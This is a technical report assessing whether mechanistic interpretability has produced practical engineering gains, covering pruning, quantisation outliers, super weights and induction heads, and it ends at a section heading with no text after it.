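# Does mechanistic understanding of AI models pay off in engineering?

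## What mechanistic understanding is and what counts as a payoff

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. It is needed because developers don't write the method a network uses, and in almost all cases nobody knows what that method is. Developers choose the network's structure and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough.

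Supporters of this research expect it to pay off in engineering, through smaller models, targeted repairs and better designs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes that expectation in its definition of the subject, where understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. It is less clear whether the knowledge has such uses, and researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how useful the field has been so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that many studies assume understanding makes systems safer, and calls the assumption "largely untested". Drug developers have had a similar hope for decades about target-based discovery, the search for drugs by their effect on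 a molecule that researchers believe drives a disease.

In this report, mechanistic understanding means a causal account of which internal parts of a system produce a behaviour, and how. To judge whether it helps engineering, we need to know something about what those parts are.

### What a transformer computes

Most models that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

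Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read the current vectors and add something to them. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each part only adds to it, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the parts, and researchers can examine each contribution separately.

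An attention module consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values into the stream. A head at the word "she" can thus fetch information from a name earlier in the sentence.

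The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each entry (the original design sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

Most neurons respond to several concepts, often with nothing obvious in common, and attention heads behave similarly. A popular explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with slight overlap between directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. Whether or not it is correct, researchers cannot understand much of a model by interpreting its neurons one at a time, which is why some of the tools below exist.

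### The tools

Ablation is the bluntest of these methods. A researcher removes or overwrites an internal part of the model, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average value, and sees how the model's output changes. If performance on a task collapses, the part mattered, but it may have mattered even if nothing changes, because other parts can sometimes do the same work.

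Activation patching is a more careful version. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copies a chosen set of activations $S$ from the second run into the first. The effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the first input, $\tilde h_S$ the copied activations and $M$ some measure of the output, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". A large effect means that $S$ carries information on which the answer depends.

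A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step of a computation. The best-known example completes repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, an attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, a head in the next layer (the induction head) attends to the position with that record and raises the score of the token there, C. Circuits in larger models are rarely this neat. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

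A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $z = E(h)$, a decoder $D$ turns these back into activations, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. The label is a guess until an intervention on the model confirms it, and many features turn out to have no causal role.

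A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true.

A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to average the activations on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. The engineer then adds a multiple of this vector at some layer while the model runs, without changing the weights.

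### Correlate, location, algorithm

These tools vary widely in how deeply they explain a model's behaviour. The shallowest finding is a correlate, an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour. Probes find correlates: a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. The probe may also have found a different property from the intended one. For example, a probe that seems to detect parts of speech can rely on word frequency, because the two are correlated in ordinary text. A partial safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and check its accuracy.

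Locating a behaviour in part of a model is a stronger finding, because it rests on intervention. Researchers ablate, patch or steer that part, and the behaviour changes. This shows that the part is a cause of the behaviour, but not how it works or how much of the mechanism lies elsewhere. Transformers hold the same information in many places, so a component with a strong effect may contain only a small share of the mechanism. A successful steering vector has the same limits. It can disturb several features at once, or produce its effect through a path the model does not normally use.

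An algorithm describes the steps a network takes to compute its output. The induction circuit is one example, and another comes from a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers understood this only in retrospect. They describe three steps for reaching such an account, which are breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the parts or the hypotheses were wrong, and researchers start again.

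Suppose engineers train a probe on a model's activations and it catches nearly all harmful requests. The probe is useful, but it would work equally well if nobody knew how the model recognises harm, because it requires only that activations for harmful and harmless requests lie some distance apart. Its success is therefore weak evidence that anyone knows the algorithm the model uses to recognise harm, or that knowing it would help. To show the value of knowing a model's algorithm, a case must include something that a correlate could not have supplied, such as a correct prediction about an untested kind of input or a repair whose design follows from the algorithm's steps.

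None of this counts against probes. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter has to detect a danger, and it can do so without anyone knowing the mechanism behind it. The problem arises when people list achievements that reflect different depths of understanding, then use the whole list to support a claim about the deepest kind.

### What counts as a payoff

The most explicit attempt to define practical success is the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026). In its definition, interpretability work is actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. Insights can be findings, explanations or methods, and actions are human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise".

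Orgad and colleagues measure degrees of actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies an action. A remark that the results could inform safety research scores low, and a procedure with implementation details scores high. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Early work on circuits scores low on both, but they don't fault it for this, since others built on it. Some papers propose exact ways to make training or deployment cheaper but never test them, so they are concrete but unvalidated. One example that scores high on both is a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human grandmasters.

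The definition is a good start, and its counterfactual clause is the most valuable part. It has two gaps for the purpose of judging mechanistic understanding in particular. It covers any work that explains or analyses a model, so a probe and a fully worked-out algorithm count alike. And an action can be concrete, well tested and still worse than a cheaper alternative. Orgad and colleagues do ask for comparisons with alternatives, but as a standard of evaluation and not as part of the definition. Four questions fill the gaps and can be put to any claimed success:

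1. Did the finding prompt the fix?
2. How deep was the understanding that the fix used?
3. Did the fix beat the baseline, that is, the best competing method that does not use the finding?
4. Did anyone adopt it?

We ask whether understanding prompted an improvement so that we don't credit explanations that came afterwards. Engineers often find an improvement by trial and only later learn why it works. The later explanation may be correct but have contributed nothing to the improvement. Potts (2025), defending the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that all major innovations in AI derive from extensive analysis of how networks behave. He counts even informal analysis, mixed with intuition and experiment, as interpretability work. It is hard to think of an improvement that would not count under such a broad definition, so the claim that interpretability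 leads to improvements loses most of its content.

Depth needs its own question for the reason already given: the word "mechanistic" covers everything from a classifier on activations to a verified algorithm.

Much of the literature lacks baselines. Orgad and colleagues describe a habit of "grading on a curve", comparing interpretability methods only with each other. An engineer with a misbehaving model has other options, mainly prompting (writing better instructions) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the right behaviour). If those work as well, the engineer didn't need the finding about the mechanism, even if it is true. Barez and colleagues add that papers also tend to omit simpler comparisons, against random activations or single neurons.

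Adoption matters because papers mostly report successes. Barez and colleagues describe papers that hand-pick examples, choose tasks on which the method happens to do well, and leave out failures. Publishing incentives encourage this. Orgad and colleagues note that a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Someone who adopts a method for their own product has less reason to overlook its flaws. A lack of adoption is harder to interpret. Most of these methods require access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private, and skills that few engineers outside the field have, so a good method can go unused. Any such test can expose a weak success, but it can't account for failed attempts that nobody published, so a count of published cases will make the field look more successful than it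 is.

### An early case: Zeiler and Fergus

Potts's first example of interpretability leading to a better model predates transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to find out why a famous image classifier worked and how to improve it. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had built the classifier for the 2012 ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky's entry had an error of 16.4 per cent, while the best entry using older methods had an error of 26.2 per cent.

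The classifier was a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. In Krizhevsky's design, the first-layer filters measured 11 by 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, a step size called the stride.

First-layer filters are easy to look at because they are tiny images. Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards to see what the higher layers respond to. They picked one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and reversed each layer's operations in turn until they reached pixels. One operation keeps only the largest value in each small region and has no exact inverse, so they recorded where each maximum was and put the value back there. The result is a picture of the pattern that triggered the chosen activation.

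The pictures of Krizhevsky's network showed two faults. The first-layer filters mostly detected very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the stride of four. They reduced the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to two, then retrained the network.

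| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's design, as Zeiler and Fergus reproduced it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, with the two fully connected layers widened to 8,192 units | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| The redesign, with smaller filters and stride | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The redesign, with larger middle layers as well | 37.5% | 16.0% |

These are errors on the validation images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's single best guess is wrong. Averaging the outputs of several networks lowered the error further. Five of the redesigned networks together had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent on the test images, compared with 16.4 per cent for five of Krizhevsky's. A mixture of six networks reached 14.8 per cent, the best published figure at the time.

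The evidence that understanding prompted the changes is about as strong as it could be, because Zeiler and Fergus describe the faults and then present the two changes as remedies for them. Their understanding was moderately deep. They had a causal account of one defect, since they knew where it was and knew from signal theory why a coarse stride would produce it. They had no account of how the network tells one breed of dog from another, and they didn't need one to make the repair.

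Some of the 1.6-point improvement over the baseline may come from other changes to the network and its training. The redesigned network also had denser connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers than Krizhevsky's, whose layers were split across two graphics processors. During training, Zeiler and Fergus also scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large, after seeing that a few filters dominated the first layer. They report no blind search over filter sizes and strides, which would have been the natural comparison. They did try other changes of size without guidance from the pictures. Widening the fully connected layers of the old network did not improve the top-5 error, while enlarging the middle layers of the new one reduced it by another half a point. So looking inside the network was probably better than guessing, at a time when one training run took about 12 days. But it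 was not the only way to make progress. In the 2013 challenge, Zeiler and Fergus's own entry had an error of 13.5 per cent, and Andrew Howard, working alone, got 13.6. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, place Howard's work in a separate line of improvements, which trained and tested networks on images at several scales.

People close to the work adopted the visualisation technique quickly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the competition, reports that the 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, used the technique to choose its network designs and reached 11.7 per cent error. It lists Matthew Zeiler as Clarifai's only contributor. OverFeat, another strong entry that year, used the same filter size and stride, and its team included Fergus.

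A year later Simonyan and Zisserman went further in the same direction, using filters of 3 by 3 pixels and a stride of one throughout, but for a different reason. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7-by-7 patch as one large filter with little more than half the weights, which let them build networks of up to 19 layers. Their entry came second in classification in 2014. They name Krizhevsky's network and a design from 2011 as the inspiration for their layers, not the work of Zeiler and Fergus, although that work had already found depth to be vital. When Zeiler and Fergus removed four of the eight layers from Krizhevsky's network, its top-5 error rose from 18.1 to 50.1 per cent.

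## Pruning and compressing models

Zeiler and Fergus looked inside a network to design a better one, then trained the new one from scratch. Compression starts from a network that already works and reduces the memory or computation it needs, either by pruning (removing weights, attention heads or whole layers) or by quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer bits). Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *SmoothQuant* that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit format, or five 80-gigabyte graphics processors.

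Mechanistic understanding should help with pruning, because if researchers know what each part of a model does, they should know which parts they can remove. The alternative is to score every part by something easy to compute, such as the size of a weight, and delete the parts that score lowest.

### Attention heads

Two papers from May 2019 seem to represent the two approaches. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight attention heads. They ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from the model's top-scoring output and divides the credit for it among the model's parts. They examined the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads and found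 three roles. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, clearly more often than a guess based on typical word distance would. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

To prune, they multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and went on training the model with a penalty on open gates:

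$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr).$$

The gates are random during training, so the sum is the expected number of heads still in use. Nearly all the gates settled at fully open or fully closed, and a larger $\lambda$ closed more. On the standard English–Russian data, the full model scored about 30 in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Removing 38 of its 48 encoder heads lowered that score by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25 points.

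Training determined which heads to remove without using the role labels, and Voita and colleagues checked afterwards which heads were left. The labelled heads were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had all the roles. This is good evidence that the roles are real and important, but understanding them helped explain the pruning only afterwards. As more heads were removed, some positional heads also began to track grammar, so labels from the full model no longer fully described the pruned one. Voita and colleagues left the comparison with other compression methods to future work.

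Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did without roles altogether. They ablated heads one at a time in a translation model and found that only 8 of 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference. Removing half of those eight improved the translations. To remove many heads together, they scored each head $h$ by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|,$$

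where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. The derivative gives the change in error for a small change in the head's output, so the product estimates what would happen if the output shrank to zero. The formula is equivalent to an existing method for pruning neural networks of any kind. With no retraining, it removed 20 per cent of the heads from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT, a model for classifying text, before performance noticeably fell. Removing half of BERT's heads made it 17.5 per cent faster on large batches and about 2 per cent faster on single inputs, though by then accuracy had started to suffer.

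Michel and colleagues also tried ranking heads by how much the model's performance dropped when each was ablated alone. This is a more direct causal measurement than the gradient score, but it worked less well, probably because some heads are redundant. If two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone does no damage, so both are ranked as safe to remove. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) tested a score from interpretability research, designed to explain how words in a sentence influence each other. This score worked much better than single-head ablation but only matched the gradient score. More recent work has refined the use of gradients. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes its scores after every removal, since each removal changes the importance of the remaining heads.

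Attention heads can be pruned by role. Some heads put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing such heads leaves accuracy close to that of the full model, while removing others has more varied effects and sometimes does harm. The pattern reliably identifies removable heads in deeper layers, but in early layers its reliability depends on the model. This method does use a finding about behaviour to choose which heads to remove, but the finding is shallow because it concerns where a head directs its attention, not what it computes. Heads that are safe to remove also aren't necessarily the best ones to remove. Showing that they are would require the sink score to beat a gradient score with the same number of heads removed.

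### Whole layers

Deleting a whole layer saves more than deleting a few heads, and it might be safe if the layer adds little to the residual stream. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) credit interpretability research with support for this idea. Results from the "logit lens" and "tuned lens", techniques that read off a model's provisional next-word prediction at each layer, strongly suggested that the residual stream's vectors change slowly from layer to layer.

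For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $\ell$, Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the vectors that enter and leave it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left( \frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert \, \lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert} \right).$$

Here $x_T$ is the vector at the last token. They averaged $d$ over many texts, removed the block of layers with the smallest average, connected the layers on either side, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models from the Llama 2 family kept most of their accuracy until about half their layers had been removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 35 per cent for Mistral 7B and at 20 per cent for the Qwen models.

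Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers, except for the final one, without measuring anything. Before fine-tuning, this performed much worse than the angle method, but after fine-tuning it performed almost as well. A small amount of fine-tuning therefore makes most of the information from the angles unnecessary for pruning.

The exam results also made the pruned models look better than they were. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) dropped as soon as any layers were removed. So layers that barely change the vector's direction can still matter for some abilities, and an engineer can't tell which from the angle. Knowing what the layers do would help here. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers support reasoning more than stored knowledge, but they reached that view by removing layers and looking at the results.

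In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a close relative of the angle, which they call Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\cos\angle\bigl(x_t^{(\ell)},\, x_t^{(\ell+1)}\bigr).$$

The angle is between the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at token $t$ and the vector that leaves it, and the mean is taken over many tokens. A layer scores near zero if it hardly changes the vector's direction. Deleting the 10 lowest-scoring of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B, without retraining, left the model with 91.6 per cent of its average score over 13 benchmarks. A method that merges similar layers kept 86.4 per cent. A gradient-based method kept 70.7 per cent, but it was tested without the retraining that normally follows it. Performance on one task again fell far more than the average. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, deleting layers reduced the score for summarising news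 articles from 19.4 to 0.7, while the gradient-based method reduced it to 11.5.

Men and colleagues offer a partial mechanistic explanation for the redundancy. They trace it to the common design choice of rescaling the vectors before each module but not after it, which makes later layers change the stream proportionally less. By that reasoning, the last layer should be the most expendable, yet removing it does serious harm. To find out why, they removed its two modules separately. Removing the attention module raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 7.60 to 7.65, but removing the MLP raised it to 12.35. Their explanation is that the last MLP effectively belongs to the output step that scores the next token.

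A more elaborate measurement doesn't necessarily help with pruning. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) examines how contributions accumulate across a whole model. In a side check, its measure was worse than Block Influence at ranking layers for removal.

### Single weights

The oldest simple score is the size of a weight. It works well on small networks and badly on large language models. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, one of size 50 with a weight of 0.1 and one of size 1 with a weight of 1. The first contributes 5 to the total and the second contributes 1, but pruning by size deletes the first because its weight is smaller. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the weight by the typical size of its input:

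$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of that input over a small sample of text. For each output, Wanda then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. With half the weights removed and no retraining, average accuracy on seven tasks was as follows.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
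|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Weight size | 46.9% | 53.8% | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

SparseGPT needs more computation and also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. Wanda performs about as well and can compute its pruning scores 300 times faster.

Sun and colleagues say Wanda was inspired by the discovery that, in large models, a few activation dimensions carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. But they also derive Wanda's score by simplifying SparseGPT's, and they compare it to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989. Someone who didn't know about the outliers could therefore have arrived at the same formula. The discovery seems to have guided them, and it explains why input size matters so much more in large models. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes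 the compression of a Polish language model, still gives this explanation.

### Outlier activations

The discovery behind Wanda came from quantisation, where it mattered far more. A common way to turn activations into 8-bit integers is to divide them all by the largest absolute value, multiply by 127 and round:

$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\left( \frac{127 \, x_i}{\max_j |x_j|} \right).$$

The computer reverses the scaling to recover an approximate value. If the four activations 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 60 share one scale, each integer step equals 60/127, or about 0.47, which is larger than the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. If the 60 stays in 16-bit format and the other three get their own scale, each step on that scale equals 0.8/127, or about 0.006.

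| Activation | Shared scale: integer | Recovered | Error | Outlier apart: integer | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.472 | 0.028 | 79 | 0.498 | 0.002 |
| −0.3 | −1 | −0.472 | 0.172 | −48 | −0.302 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.945 | 0.145 | 127 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | 0 | 16-bit | 60 | 0 |

The total error falls from 0.345 to 0.005, a factor of 73. With the shared scale, −0.3 is off by more than half its value, and any activation smaller than about 0.24 would become zero.

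Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found outlier activations throughout large transformers. Other researchers had already seen them in BERT-type models, but *LLM.int8()* newly showed how they grow with scale and affect quantisation. In small models, they appear in some layers some of the time. At around 6.7 billion parameters, they appear in every layer and affect about three-quarters of token positions, and standard 8-bit methods fail. A model of this size produces about 150,000 outliers on a 2,048-token text, all in the same six dimensions of the residual stream.

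When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 per cent. Engineers therefore can't just clip the outliers. Giving each token its own scale doesn't help either, because nearly every token has an outlier in the same few dimensions.

The remedy, LLM.int8(), follows almost directly from Dettmers and colleagues' analysis of the outliers, which they call "critical" to the design. It multiplies every dimension containing a value of 6 or more in 16-bit format and the other 99.9 per cent in 8-bit. On a 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. The best method without the split reached 13.47. LLM.int8() matched the original 12.45 and cut memory use by about half.

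The split had a practical drawback, because graphics processors don't handle mixed formats efficiently. Xiao and colleagues used another regularity, that an outlier dimension is consistently large for all tokens. They divided each dimension $j$ of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplied the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$s_j = \frac{\max |X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max |W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

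The usual setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, splits the difficulty equally between activations and weights. Suppose the four numbers in the example are the largest in their dimensions, and the largest weight in each dimension is 1. Then 60 becomes 7.7 and 0.3 becomes 0.55, so the ratio between them falls from 200 to 14. With this change, everything can run in 8-bit. Models ran up to 1.56 times as fast as in 16-bit and used about half the memory, and a model with 530 billion parameters fitted on one machine with eight processors.

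The natural baseline is to use more scales, each covering fewer numbers, without studying the outliers. ZeroQuant, developed at the same time as LLM.int8(), did this and worked on a model with 20 billion parameters, but Xiao and colleagues found that it failed on one with 175 billion.

### Super weights

Researchers later traced some outliers to individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that deleting a single "super weight" out of billions can multiply perplexity by about a thousand and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple, where most of them worked, presents the finding as a way to compress models better. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLPs ("experts") and send each token through only a few. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* similarly finds that a very small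 group of experts is pivotal to the model's computation.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) retested the claim. Deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed wrecked all five models they tried, and in OLMo 7B perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models they deleted the largest weights instead, with no effect. They infer that the phenomenon is not universal, but the evidence for that is weak because they did not use the original detection method on those models. The result does show that a weight's size alone doesn't identify it as a super weight.

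They also tested whether engineers could fine-tune a model by training only its most important weights, which they chose by size. Doing this to OLMo 1B cut its accuracy on school science questions from 61 per cent to about 25, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised it to 64. So knowing which weights a model can't lose helped engineers decide what to protect, but those weights were a worse choice for fine-tuning than random ones.

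### Compression by circuit or feature

None of these methods uses circuits or SAE features to choose what to remove. Surveys differ on how much interpretability has contributed to efficiency. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists efficiency as one of three areas where mechanistic interpretability brings tangible improvements. Orgad and colleagues list some proposals for cheaper training and deployment as unvalidated. The surveys probably differ partly because they define mechanistic interpretability differently. Zhang and colleagues count magnitude analysis and gradient detection as ways of localising behaviour, so under their definition both Wanda and the gradient score for heads could count as mechanistic interpretability.

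Circuits may also be hard to use for pruning because each describes one behaviour, while a compressed model has to keep thousands. An attention head outside the circuit for completing repeated patterns may be essential for translation, so an engineer would need circuits for every behaviour the model's users care about. An importance score averaged over ordinary text covers many behaviours at once, though crudely. Circuits look more promising for a model with one narrow job, or for checking which abilities a pruned model has lost.

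### The four questions applied

| Finding | Prompted the fix? | Depth of understanding | Beat the baseline? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head roles (Voita and colleagues) | No, learned gates chose the heads | Roles inferred from attention patterns | Not compared with other compression methods | No role-based method to adopt |
| Layers that change little (Gromov and colleagues, Men and colleagues) | Partly | Correlate | Yes without retraining, barely after fine-tuning | As a yardstick in later research |
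| Input size in Wanda (Sun and colleagues) | Partly | Location of large activations | Clearly better than weight size, level with SparseGPT | As a reference method in later research |
| Outlier dimensions (Dettmers and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues) | Yes | Location, confirmed by ablation | Yes, in large models | Yes, in public software from 2022 |

Research on outlier activations is the clear success. Dettmers and colleagues released their method in the bitsandbytes library and in Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard toolkit for running open models. Xiao and colleagues built theirs into FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for serving models. These releases are weaker evidence than adoption by outsiders, because the inventors made them and several worked at Hugging Face or Nvidia. But the separate team that built GLM-130B also used the findings to store the model's weights in 8 bits.

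To achieve this, engineers needed to know where the outliers were, that they stayed in the same dimensions and that the model depended on them, but not how they arise or what the model uses them for. Three years later, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) gave a fuller explanation of a related phenomenon, tokens whose whole vectors are unusually large, tracing it to particular directions in the weight matrices. Wang et al. used this explanation to improve quantisation further, but 8-bit models had already been in use for years.

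## Designing architectures and handling long text

Defenders of interpretability most often cite successes in changing a model's design or the way it handles long text, rather than in pruning or quantising a finished model. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to two language-model designs, H3 and Based, and also lists research on attention sinks and register tokens.

Most of these cases concern a weakness of the transformer. Attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model has to keep them in memory, in the key-value cache. As the text gets longer, the cache grows and each new token takes longer to produce. Engineers therefore look for designs that use less attention, or for parts of the cache they can throw away. Knowing what attention is doing should help with both.

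### Induction heads

An induction head is the second half of the two-step copying circuit described earlier. The first head records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses that record to repeat what followed the current token last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where a model with induction heads predicts the end of "The Dursleys" much better after the name has appeared before.

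Induction heads work for any tokens, including random ones, but they also cause mistakes. Once a model has them, it gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues argue that this mechanism may produce most in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text. They measured this by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumps early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, and induction heads form in the same short period. One-layer models show neither change, as the explanation predicts, because the mechanism's second step needs the output of the first.

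They then tested the explanation by changing the design. If the first step only tells each position what came before it, a model that gets this information for free shouldn't need a second layer. So they mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a number that head $h$ learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Knowing the steps let researchers correctly predict how an untried design would behave, which is the kind of evidence a correlate can't supply.

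Ablation experiments supported the same conclusion. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task without their induction heads, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that, on a simplified task, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the text's length.

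The account of induction heads is still incomplete. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online debate among researchers, estimated that replacing induction heads with code that only does exact copying would recover just 10 to 20 per cent of the loss caused by ablating the heads.

### From recall tests to H3 and Based

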